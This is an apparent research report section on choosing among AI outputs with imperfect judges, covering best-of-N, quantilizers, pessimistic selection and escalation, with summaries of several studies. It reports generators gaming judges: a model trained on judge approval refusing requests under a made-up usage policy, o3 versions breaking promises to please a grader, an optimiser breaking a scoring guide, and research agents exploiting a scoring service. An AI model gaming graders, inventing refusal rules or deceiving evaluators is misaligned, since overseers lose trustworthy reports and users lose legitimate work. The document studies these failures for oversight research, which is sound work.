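The formulas for selection assume that the generator does not tailor its answers to the judge. Under that assumption, the judge's mistakes are random, and T and F stay the same however many candidates the judge evaluates. The assumption fails if developers trained the generator on the judge's approval, if the generator can see its scores and adjust to them, or if it tends to produce the wrong answers among those the judge rates equally. The wrong answers are then concentrated among those the judge fails to detect, and selection can do much more harm than it could if the judge's errors were random.

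### When ties go to wrong answers

Suppose the generator in the theorem example writes N proofs in private, predicts the judge's verdict on each, and submits one that will pass. A neutral generator picks at random among the passing proofs. A hostile one submits a correct proof only if no wrong proof would pass.

Each proof has an 8 percent chance of being correct and acceptable, an 18 percent chance of being wrong and acceptable, and a 74 percent chance of being unacceptable. The hostile generator therefore submits a correct proof with probability 0.82^N − 0.74^N.

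| Proofs written (N) | Judge accepts a proof | Correct proof, neutral generator | Correct proof, hostile generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 70% | 22% | 15% |
| 16 | 99% | 31% | 3% |
| 100 | 100% | 31% | 0% |

The judge accepts a proof equally often in both cases, so no one could tell from its records which generator it faced. With 16 proofs, the hostile generator does worse than a single random draw, because the extra computation gives it more wrong proofs to choose from.

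Exact ties are rare when the judge gives scores, but near-ties are common. Take the noisy judge from the earlier section, whose errors are twice as spread out as true quality. Choosing its favourite from 16 candidates gains 0.79 standard deviations of quality. Now suppose that whoever chooses knows the true quality of every candidate, and will give up a little of the judge's score to get a worse one. If the choice keeps a share c of the usual top score, and the correlation between score and quality is ρ (0.45 here), then

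expected quality = m × (ρc − √(1 − ρ²) × √(1 − c²))

where m is 1.77 for 16 candidates.

| Share of the judge's score given up | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 0.56 |
| 5% | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.02 |
| 20% | −0.32 |

Accepting a score 1 percent lower removes more than a quarter of the gain in quality, and accepting one 10 percent lower removes nearly all of it. Many candidates score almost as well as the top-scoring one, but they vary widely in quality.

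Fabien Roger found this pattern with real models in 2024, in *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*. A weak model wrote many solutions to competition problems, and a weak judge, trained on solutions labelled right or wrong, scored them. When Roger simply took the top-scoring solution, correctness often rose and then fell as N grew, the ordinary Goodhart pattern. Roger then chose the solution with the highest value of

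(1 − ε) × weak judge's score − ε × strong judge's score

The strong judge came from DeepSeekMath, a better mathematics model, so the second term favoured solutions that a more competent judge rated as wrong. With a small ε, the share of correct solutions fell a long way before the weak judge's score started to drop. Roger concluded that less selection would have been better in this setting.

Roger describes these as quick results from a project that changed direction, and warns that the setup is unrealistic. A developer with a trusted weak judge can use its scores directly and has little reason to let an untrusted model do the scoring. An untrusted generator is a more realistic danger, but it would have to write subtly bad reasoning itself, which Roger thinks is probably harder than selecting it. Best-of-N also differs from training, and only training experiments could show how large a tilt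 a hostile model could introduce undetected. Roger did not train the strong judge to imitate the weak one, which might have changed the result. The experiment is not evidence that current generators behave this way, but it shows that a steady score from a weak judge cannot rule out a large loss of quality.

### Training on the judge's approval

A generator can reach the same result without any hostile preference. Suppose a developer repeatedly collects the proofs that the judge accepts and trains the generator to write proofs in those proportions. At the start, 10 of every 100 proofs are correct and 90 are wrong. One of the wrong proofs has a flaw that the judge never notices, so the judge always accepts it. The judge accepts the other 89 often enough to make F 20 percent overall at the start. T stays at 80 percent throughout.

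| Rounds of training | Proofs the judge accepts | Proofs that are correct | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 41% | 31% | 24% |
| 2 | 63% | 60% | 38% |
| 4 | 82% | 79% | 91% |
| 10 | 90% | 52% | 100% |
| 20 | 98% | 10% | 100% |

The first four rounds help a lot because they remove the errors that the judge usually catches. After that, training mostly replaces correct proofs, which the judge sometimes rejects, with flawed ones that it never rejects. The judge's approval rises the whole time. Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as before, but repeated training has no such limit. Here, the share of proofs with the undetectable flaw rises from 1 percent to 90 percent. By then T is below F, so using the same judge to select among the trained generator's proofs would make the results worse.

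In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of training models on a judge's approval. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, and then used those judges to train generators. Some judges scored answers immediately, while others reasoned first. The two kinds agreed with the standard almost equally well on a fixed set of answers.

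In training with judges that scored immediately, the training judge's scores kept rising while those from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. With judges that reasoned first, both sets of scores rose to a very high level, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the generator had learned to refuse the user's request, cite a usage policy it had made up, and declare its refusal appropriate.

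This strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a public benchmark. In creative writing, a generator with 8 billion parameters won about 90 percent of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several frontier models. Neither gpt-oss-120b nor GPT-4.1 had scored the generator's outputs during training, so a second, stronger judge may not protect against outputs shaped to please the first. The small judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and both larger models come from OpenAI, so a less closely related judge might have done better, and a person reading a few outputs would have noticed the strategy at once.

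### Generators that act on beliefs about their grader

In that experiment, the generator learned one trick that worked. A more general strategy would be to work out what any grader rewards and supply it. A grader is whatever process scores a model's outputs, usually in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning encourages this strategy. This is hard to test because a model that seeks a high score behaves the same as one that pursues the developer's goal whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

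Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

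The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that built up its capabilities without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. It also grew on a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

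Højmark and colleagues then used harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. On average, the model sided increasingly with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law. The model's choices changed much less when it had to choose between two other parties. The shift toward the grader was strong on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

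The method has complications. At the early stage, both copies broke the promise less often than the model had before it was given any documents, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent in general. Later versions might also absorb the documents better, although Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and found that none accounted for the results. They tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

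These were unreleased versions of an older model, so the percentages are weak evidence about systems in use today. The direction of the trend matters more for selection. If a generator shapes its outputs to please the judge, drawing more candidates produces more attempts to please the judge rather than more independent attempts at the task.

Estimates of T and F could also mislead. Developers measure these rates on tasks with known answers. A grader-seeking generator would tend to be accurate on those tasks because correct work earns approval, but it may behave differently on tasks where it predicts that the judge will reward something else. Højmark and colleagues raise the same concern about alignment evaluations, where such a model could score well regardless of how it would behave without oversight.

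### Loops that adjust to their scores

A model can adapt to a judge without being retrained. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) ran AI systems that reviewed contracts and rated software, and the adaptation happened in their written instructions. An optimiser, itself a language model, repeatedly rewrote the instructions and kept whichever version scored best.

In one case, a judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser found that this judge favoured certain terms, so it instructed the system to begin every explanation with them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system became no better at finding defects.

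In another case, the optimiser was supposed to improve the instructions of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5, but replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The surrounding program could no longer read the judge's replies and recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's earlier ratings, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the broken version.

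Wahi concludes that an optimiser converges on whatever its judge accepts, so its output fits the task only as far as the judge is accurate. Four successive rewordings of the scoring guide left the software judge's exact agreement with the reference scores at or below its original 46 percent. Agreement rose to 52 percent when Wahi required the judge to write its reasons before its score.

Wahi now lets fixed mechanical checks overrule the judge's approval. The test sets also include cases that no honest system could pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. These are one engineer's observations from single runs on sets of 9 to 100 cases, and a model supplied most of the reference scores for software. They show that such failures occur in practice, but not how common they are.

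### Judging research proposals before anyone runs them

Research is the hardest use of a weak judge because the right answer is often slow or expensive to get, or never comes. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a case where answers are expensive. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how developers train small language models. Reinforcement learning could require scores for about 25,600 proposals, and they estimate that running them all would cost more than $16 million. They therefore had GPT-6 Sol predict each proposal's benefit from the records of 100 earlier experiments. GPT-6 Sol was probably more capable overall than Qwen3.8-27B, and was a weak judge only because it didn't know how the proposed experiments would turn out.

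Early in training, the judge ranked the better of two proposals higher 72 percent of the time. By the end, with the judge's records unchanged, that figure had fallen to 37 percent, which is worse than chance. The generator had moved towards proposals that the judge overrated. For one family of models, the judge predicted that a harmful change would help, and the share of proposals containing that change grew from 30 to 79 percent.

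Lin and colleagues corrected this by pausing training a few times to run the new proposals that the judge rated highest and add the results to the judge's records. The judge's accuracy then ended at 61 percent, and the share of proposals with the harmful change fell to 8 percent. The table compares ways of using 200 real experiments. It shows the average improvement in text prediction from the trained generator's proposals, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

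| How the 200 experiments were spent | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| 100 at the start, then the top-rated new proposals | 17.1 |
| All 200 at the start | 14.8 |
| 100 at the start, then new proposals at random | 10.8 |

Checking the proposals the judge rated highest worked best because training is about to reinforce them, and random checks can miss the overrated ones. The middle row shows that, despite the fall in accuracy, a judge that started with more records still supported most of the improvement at the point where Lin and colleagues made this comparison.

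The remedy depends on being able to test a proposal and get a definite number. That is usually possible in capabilities research, where the question is whether a model improved. It is much less clear what experiment would settle whether a model is safe.

### Nine research agents and an automatic score

Some alignment problems do have a numerical measure of progress. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes in detail the Anthropic project mentioned earlier, in which nine agents worked on weak-to-strong training. The agents worked in parallel, shared their findings, and submitted predictions to a scoring service, which held the correct labels and returned the share of the performance gap recovered.

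Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on data about which chat replies people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If 1,000 methods were equally good, random variation would put the best score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Picking the top score once could therefore produce a difference of 0.74 only if the standard deviation were about 0.23.

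The agents also exploited the scoring in ways no researcher had predicted. They relied on accidental patterns in the data, took advantage of repeated submissions, and obtained some answers without solving the research problem. When the researchers blocked one method, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The scoring service had every correct label, which made it a far better judge than anyone could have for open-ended research, yet it still gave high scores to work that did not answer the research question.

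Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the ideas on data that the agents had not used to develop them. The best idea worked on both mathematics and programming. The second worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were poor there. The team then tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. They suspect that they had not found a good way to draw out the model's preferences, but they also note that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

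Unless told otherwise, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own labels. Nine agents may therefore supply far fewer than nine independent candidates to select from. Giving each agent a different starting direction kept the ideas varied, sped up progress and improved the final score.

Wen and colleagues consider automated research already practical for problems that have a score, and expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. They say a general solution to weak-to-strong training would help with problems that have no score. They also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them, which supports the view that judging is easier than doing. But they expect that if developers reward only outcomes, agents will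 eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest training agents to keep their work understandable.

### Research that a score cannot settle

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, argues that success on scored problems may not carry over to the most important ones. Alignment research aims to estimate reliably whether the next model is safe. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge what the results imply. The paper calls such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that they have no clear criteria and people get them wrong in systematic ways.

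The paper's central argument is that training agents on human approval selects against the errors that reviewers notice, so those disappear and the ones they overlook remain. Each accepted piece of work then looks better, but its remaining errors are harder to find. This can happen even if the agents intend no harm. In the training example above, the judge's approval likewise keeps rising long after correctness has started to fall.

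Other features of AI-run research could make the remaining errors even harder to catch. Agents may make mistakes that no person would, such as giving an honesty test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They may also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Human researchers chose the measure in Anthropic's study, but agents may eventually design such measures themselves, and a flaw in one would affect all the research that used it.

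Even correct studies can together lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose the chance that a model is dangerous is 50 percent before any research, and ten studies all find it safe. Each study always finds a safe model safe, and finds a dangerous one safe half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance of danger falls to 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, in which case they would find any model safe. The chance of danger is then 9 percent, and further studies with that assumption could not reduce it much. The paper argues that AI agents make this problem worse, because copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their assumptions.

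In most sciences, later results expose such errors. The paper argues that alignment researchers cannot count on this, because the error may be exposed by the release of a dangerous model.

One possible answer is to limit how hard the agents optimise, since a reasonable measure may stay reliable under moderate optimisation. Someone then has to explain why the limit is low enough for this measure and these agents. Good test results cannot establish this, because the tests themselves may not be trustworthy under that much optimisation. In Roger's experiment, for instance, the weak judge's score did not show that selection had gone too far.

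If people have to justify the whole process before starting it, they need much the same safety argument as for an alignment method they had designed themselves, though agents could still do most of the experimental work. A convincing justification might also apply to a simpler process that leaves the agents fewer choices, which would be easier to analyse. Instead of justifying the process in advance, people could check the agents' reasoning as well as their results, but this brings back the original problem of a weak judge.

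The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more hopeful case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which divides research by how people evaluate it. People judge some work by whether a number improved. In normal science, researchers interpret experiments and test predictions, which is less clear-cut but has a strong record of progress. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue about the answer, and they often fail to agree.

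Carlsmith considers much of alignment research normal science and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it. Agents could then do much of this work, including experiments on oversight itself, and the results would help people evaluate the conceptual work. The first goal is also modest, because agents need only match the best human researchers, whose work other people already assess. And because many industries need ways to evaluate difficult AI work, alignment researchers would not have to solve the problem alone.

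An evaluator can also look at the process that produced an output. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one. For an AI system, evaluators could study how the model behaves on tasks that people can check, or examine its internal workings. Either kind of evidence would help against a generator that exploits a judge, because it does not depend on finding the flaw in a particular output. But Carlsmith warns that a model that deliberately deceives its evaluators could corrupt the evidence about its behaviour, and that research would then have to meet a higher standard.

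The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Carlsmith accepts that a safety argument for automated researchers is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk. He hopes people can do enough of this themselves to get started. The Institute's researchers think even routine experiments involve conceptual judgements about what to test and how to interpret the results, so errors could accumulate before the agents are good enough to help.

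Both sides propose similar experiments that could help settle the matter. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in a field such as string theory from a model's training data, then testing whether physicists from other specialities can reach those results with the model's help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recommends using tasks that only experts can judge, and completed research that the agents have never seen. In these tests, someone other than the weak judge knows the right answer, so researchers could count the convincing errors that the judge accepts.

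## How much selection to apply, and when to decline to choose

A developer with a weak judge has to decide how many candidates to sample (N), what standard a candidate must meet, and when to reject them all. All three choices depend on how well the judge separates candidates for the same task, which common tests of judges don't measure.

### Testing the judge on one task at a time

Suppose a judge gives high scores to every answer to an easy question and low scores to every answer to a hard one. Its scores track quality well across a dataset, but they can't help choose among answers to the same question, because those answers all get the same score.

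In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer it scored highest captured 21 percent of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one, a share Landesberg calls recovery. Ties were one cause of the low recovery, since the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs it had to separate.

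Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The reference scores are only a stand-in for quality, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between the first two columns.

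The test also has to resemble the real decision. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67 percent, but it was no better at separating similar answers. With two candidates, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly raised its recovery from 21 to 61 percent. With four candidates, comparing every pair worked worse than scoring each answer, and GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26 to 12 percent.

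Judges have similar trouble with research. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took records and reports from AI research agents and inserted one realistic error into each, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim. They checked whether judges scored the original higher. The best of 14 judges did so for 46 percent of reasoning errors, 55 percent of errors in using tools and 48 percent of errors in reports. Ties count as failures, so a judge that always scores both versions the same gets zero rather than 50 percent.

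Accuracy fell further when judges had to pick the original from a set that also held four to seven flawed versions. Part of the drop is expected because a random guess is right half the time with a pair and at most one time in five with these sets. Best-of-N still depends on the lower accuracy, since it also requires picking from a set. Showing the judge one step at a time raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning errors from 37 to 56 percent.

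### Choosing N from a labelled pilot

Iyengar uses such measurements to make a plan. The method starts with a pilot, which is a set of tasks with known answers, each of which the generator has attempted several times (typically 8 to 64).

1. Label each candidate right or wrong, and record the judge's verdict or score.
2. Estimate how p, T and F vary between tasks, and how often repeated calls to the judge repeat a mistake.
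3. Predict the chance of ending with a correct answer for every affordable combination of generator, N, acceptance threshold and number of judge calls.
4. Use the combination with the highest prediction.

A plan's regret is how far its success rate falls below that of the best combination in hindsight. Iyengar reports that the planner's regret on new tasks was 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. On the GPQA science questions, for example, always asking the judge once lost 2.6 points and always asking nine times lost 3.8. For an agent that repairs software, the planner used no judge when there was one attempt, a lenient threshold when there were two, and a stricter one when there were four or more. Regret was 2.4 points for a version that assumed the same T and F for every bug and 0.3 for one that let them vary.

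The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor. Write each forecast as the true success rate plus an error. The chosen setting has the highest forecast, so

success of best setting − success of chosen setting ≤ error for chosen setting − error for best setting

Forecast errors that affect all settings equally don't change which setting looks best. On competition mathematics with a simulated judge, the largest forecast error averaged 11 points, while regret was only 0.5. A developer can therefore trust the planner's choice of N more than its estimate of how often the answers will be right, but the reliance test depends on that estimate.

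The method assumes that the overseer can label tasks like those in actual use, with attempts from the same generator. The evidence for it is mainly experimental, because Iyengar's theoretical guarantee allows a loss of more than 60 points with 70 pilot tasks and 70 new ones. The planner also scores giving no answer the same as giving a wrong one. A developer who considers a wrong answer worse should have the planner maximise the value formula from the earlier section, which can lead it to choose zero attempts.

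### Quantilizers

Another approach is to limit how far selection can go wrong even if nobody has found the judge's worst errors. Suppose the generator writes a correct proof 10 percent of the time. The judge scores correct proofs at 0.9, their true quality, and most wrong proofs at 0. But one proof in 1,000 is worthless and has a flaw the judge misses, so it scores 1. Best-of-N returns a correct proof 95 percent of the time with 44 candidates, the best number, but 37 percent of the time with 1,000.

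A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the generator's outputs, as ranked by the judge. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). In the proof example, with q at 10 percent, 99 percent of the returned proofs are correct, because the overrated ones make up only 1 percent of the top 10 percent.

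The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let P(x) be the probability that the generator produces output x, and Q(x) the probability that the quantilizer returns it. Inside the top fraction, Q(x) = P(x)/q, and outside it, Q(x) = 0. So Q(x) is never more than P(x)/q. If h(x) is the harm that x does, and is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(x)h(x)

The sum on the right is the generator's expected harm without selection. The judge's accuracy doesn't appear, so the bound holds however bad the judge is.

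To apply the rule, a developer can draw M candidates, keep the top qM and pick one of them at random. For a given q, the same bound holds for any M, so drawing more samples doesn't have to increase selection pressure. Best-of-16 is the case where M is 16 and q is 1/16. Drawing 1,600 candidates and picking from the top 100 has the same bound but makes better use of the judge. With the earlier judge whose errors are twice as spread out as quality, expected quality rises from 0.79 to 0.88 standard deviations. The LessWrong essay *when to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no other rule achieves a higher expected score under the same limit on Q(x)/P(x).

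The overseer has to know how harmful the generator is without selection. The bound is uninformative for common mistakes. With a q of 1/16, it allows 16 times the generator's error rate, which is more than 100 percent if the generator errs 90 percent of the time. The bound also fails if side effects can be good as well as bad, because large harms and benefits can cancel in the generator's average, and selection can then pick out the harms.

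If an overseer checks m outputs and finds none harmful, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/m, at 95 percent confidence. To keep the harmful share of returned outputs below H, q must therefore be at least 3/(mH). With 300 clean checks and a limit of 5 percent, q must be at least 20 percent, so selection can make no output more than five times as likely as it was before. With 3,000 clean checks, q could fall to 2 percent, which allows ten times as much selection pressure.

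### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from a different measurement, the judge's root-mean-square error ε on the generator's ordinary outputs. Selection shifts weight towards some outputs, and the judge may be much less accurate on those. Let C be the average of Q(x)/P(x) over the selected outputs, which Huang and colleagues call the coverage coefficient (unrelated to coverage in this report's sense). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

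average overestimate among selected outputs ≤ ε√C

For a quantilizer, C is 1/q, and for best-of-N it is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. In the proof example, ε is only 0.03 because the judge is wrong about one proof in 1,000. The bound on the overestimate is 0.09 for best-of-16 and 0.71 for best-of-1,000, and the actual overestimates are 0.02 and 0.63, so heavy selection can produce a large overestimate even when the average error is small.

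Huang and colleagues also prove that every algorithm suffers this kind of loss in some cases, falling short of a better rule by at least a quarter of ε√C, where C is measured for the better rule. If good outputs are rare, C is large, and more computation can't replace a more accurate judge.

Their algorithm maximises the judge's score minus a penalty that grows with C. The solution gives each output the weight

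Q(x)/P(x) = max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm uses rejection sampling to draw an output with roughly these weights. Best-of-N gives everything to the top score, however narrow its lead, while here a slightly higher score earns only a slightly higher weight. With a suitable β, Huang and colleagues prove that the method achieves the best guarantee possible in their setting, and that its performance doesn't degrade as N grows. In their tests on school mathematics, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell, while accuracy under the new method rose and levelled off.

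The overseer must estimate ε to choose β well, and that requires knowing the true quality of a sample of ordinary outputs. This is easier than knowing the judge's errors on the outputs it scores highest. But a sample can still miss the errors that matter. In the example, a sample of 300 proofs would contain no overrated proofs 74 percent of the time.

### Softening the ranking

Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse a simpler adjustment. They draw N candidates and pick one with probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is a temperature. A temperature near zero gives best-of-N, and a very high one gives a uniformly random draw.

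In one model, the generator predicts a number, and the judge scores each prediction by its squared distance from the judge's own target. If that target is close to the truth, error keeps falling as the number of samples, N, grows. If the target is far off, error can fall and then rise, so a finite N is best. For a fixed N, there can also be a best temperature.

Halder and Pehlevan trace both effects to two quantities that an overseer can estimate from labelled candidates. Let d be the difference between a candidate's score and the average score. With many candidates and gentle selection, the expected quality is approximately

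average quality + Cov(quality, score)/τ + Cov(quality, d²)/(2τ²)

Selection starts to help if the first covariance is positive. If the second is negative, candidates with unusual scores tend to be worse, and stronger selection eventually backfires. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best temperature:

τ = −Cov(quality, d²) / Cov(quality, score)

Because covariances are averages, they can miss rare errors. In the proof example, the second covariance is positive, so this approximation does not reveal the problem with the overrated proofs.

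Halder and Pehlevan found both a best N and a best temperature on school mathematics, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as generator and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as judge. A more detailed prompt for the judge lowered the best temperature, so a better judge supported harder selection. Halder and Pehlevan present these results as qualitative support for the theoretical model. Even with a much better judge, Llama's error fell slowly as candidates were added, and their fitted curve implies that halving it takes about 40 times as many.

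The table compares the four rules on the proof example. Each figure is the chance of returning a correct proof, and every rule except best-of-N chooses from a very large pool.

| Rule | Too little pressure | Good setting | Too much pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 34% (N = 4) | 95% (N = 44) | 37% (N = 1,000) |
| Quantilizer | 20% (q = 50%) | 99% (q = 10%) | 90% (q = 1%) |
| Pessimistic selection | 26% (β = 0.5) | 99% (β = 0.05) | 89% (β = 0.001) |
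| Softened ranking | 40% (τ = 0.5) | 97% (τ = 0.1) | 40% (τ = 0.02) |

Someone must choose a setting for every rule, and the good settings work because proofs that the judge overrates are rare. If training on the judge's approval had made overrated proofs as common as correct ones, each rule would return them at least as often as correct proofs.

### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger check

Sometimes a reliable check exists but takes too much work to use every time, such as a day of an expert's work. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies when to use it. The paper first assumes that the weak judge's score is calibrated, so that answers with a score of 0.7 are right 70 percent of the time. The best policy then has two thresholds. It accepts answers above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the strong check.

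Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to having an expert check an answer, 20 to accepting a wrong answer and 5 to rejecting a correct one. Let w be the probability that the answer is correct. Accepting it without a check has an expected loss of 20(1 − w), which is below 1 if w is above 95 percent. Rejecting it without a check has an expected loss of 5w, which is below 1 if w is below 20 percent. The expert checks answers for which w is between 20 and 95 percent.

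Since real scores are rarely calibrated, Kiyani and colleagues give an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as results come in. When the strong check finds a wrong answer, the upper threshold rises if the weak judge would have accepted that answer and falls slightly if not. The lower threshold moves in a similar way when the strong check finds correct answers. The algorithm also sends a random share of the confident cases to the strong check, because otherwise nobody would learn about wrong answers that the weak judge confidently accepts.

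The overseer sets a target for F and another for the share of correct answers rejected. Both rates stay below their targets plus a margin that shrinks over time, whatever the tasks, generator or weak judge. If the algorithm audits one confident decision in ten, the margin is still more than 9 percentage points after 10,000 wrong answers, at 95 percent confidence. In the experiments, however, the error rates settled close to their targets.

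On small sudoku puzzles, using the strong check at every step solved 44.2 percent, and using the weak judge alone solved 33.6 percent. The algorithm solved 43.1 percent with 46 percent fewer strong checks. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak judge's scores were less decisive.

Limiting F does not by itself limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With both targets at 15 percent and a generator that is right one time in ten, as few as 39 percent of accepted answers could be correct. The guarantee also averages over all tasks, so errors can concentrate on the hard ones.

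Escalation works only if the weak judge's uncertainty is informative. Landesberg found that escalating the prompts where the judge's top two scores were closest did little better than escalating at random. Asking the judge for a range around each score and escalating the prompts with the widest ranges captured 26 percent of the possible gain. In the proof example, the overrated proofs have the highest possible score, so only the random audits would find them.

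### Testing the winner with a separate judge

In the earlier example with 16 candidates and a noisy judge, the winner's score averages 3.95, which overstates its true average quality of 0.79. A second judge that took no part in the choice doesn't have this bias if its errors are independent of the first judge's. Even if equally noisy, it would give the winner 0.79 on average. Over 100 tasks the standard error would be about 0.22, small enough to show that selection helped. A developer without labelled answers could repeat this for several values of N and stop where the second judge's average stops rising.

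Shared errors weaken the test. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli found among nine models, the second judge would give the winner an average score of 2.05, three fifths of it error. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the generator also fooled two larger judges that had played no part in training. The overseer therefore has to know how strongly the judges' errors are correlated, which still requires some labelled answers.

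Landesberg ran a test of this kind. GPT-4.1-mini chose among four answers from Llama-3.3-70B to each of 24 prompts, and the stronger GPT-5.2 scored the choices. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.70 overall, but recovery was only 2.2 percent. The sample is small, but the setup is closer to ordinary best-of-N than Landesberg's main test, where the candidates came from several models and prompts.

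If the developer samples another answer whenever the second judge rejects one, that judge becomes part of the selection. Its approval can still make accepted answers more reliable, but its score for the final winner is inflated, like the first judge's, so an unbiased measurement needs a third judge.

### When to accept nothing

Best-of-N always returns a candidate, even if the judge rates none as good. With 16 candidates, the strict judge from the earlier section rates none as good 26 percent of the time. The table shows the effect of returning nothing in those cases.

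| Outcome per 100 tasks | Always return the top proof | Return only proofs rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 58 | 57 |
| Wrong proof | 42 | 17 |
| Nothing | 0 | 26 |

Declining to choose loses one correct proof and avoids 25 wrong ones. A developer should be able to find such a floor with a small pilot, because the floor depends on how the judge scores common candidates, not on the extreme top of its scale.

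The right floor depends on the costs. In the expert example, if no strong check is available, accepting an answer is worthwhile only when its chance of being correct is above 80 percent, the value of C/(B + C) from the earlier condition. All other cases should get no answer, including those between 20 and 80 percent that would have gone to the expert.

A developer should also decline to select among candidates if the pilot can't show that T is higher than F for similar candidates. The developer can then either use a single draw or give no answer, because more candidates only add opportunities for error.

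### Whether easy tasks can set N for hard ones

All these methods need some labelled answers, but amplified oversight is meant for tasks that nobody can label. Labels from easier tasks are the obvious substitute. Sun and colleagues found that judges trained on easy problems improved results on harder ones, which gives some reason for hope. But even when a judge is useful on hard tasks, the best N for those tasks can be quite different from the best N for easy ones.

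How much selection to apply depends partly on base accuracy. In the earlier example, drawing more samples with the same judge helped on the easy task but hurt on the hard one.

T and F may also change. Iyengar found that both varied with difficulty on the GPQA questions. Without accounting for this variation, the planner predicted that nine judge calls would raise success by 10.0 points with 64 candidates, but the actual gain was 4.8. Replacing the generator also causes forecasting errors. When Iyengar used a small group of the oldest software agents as a pilot, every forecasting method badly underestimated how many bugs later agents could fix.

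An overseer can observe one thing on hard tasks without labels, which is how often the judge accepts a candidate. If T and F carry over from easy tasks, this reveals the base accuracy:

p = (acceptance rate − F) / (T − F)

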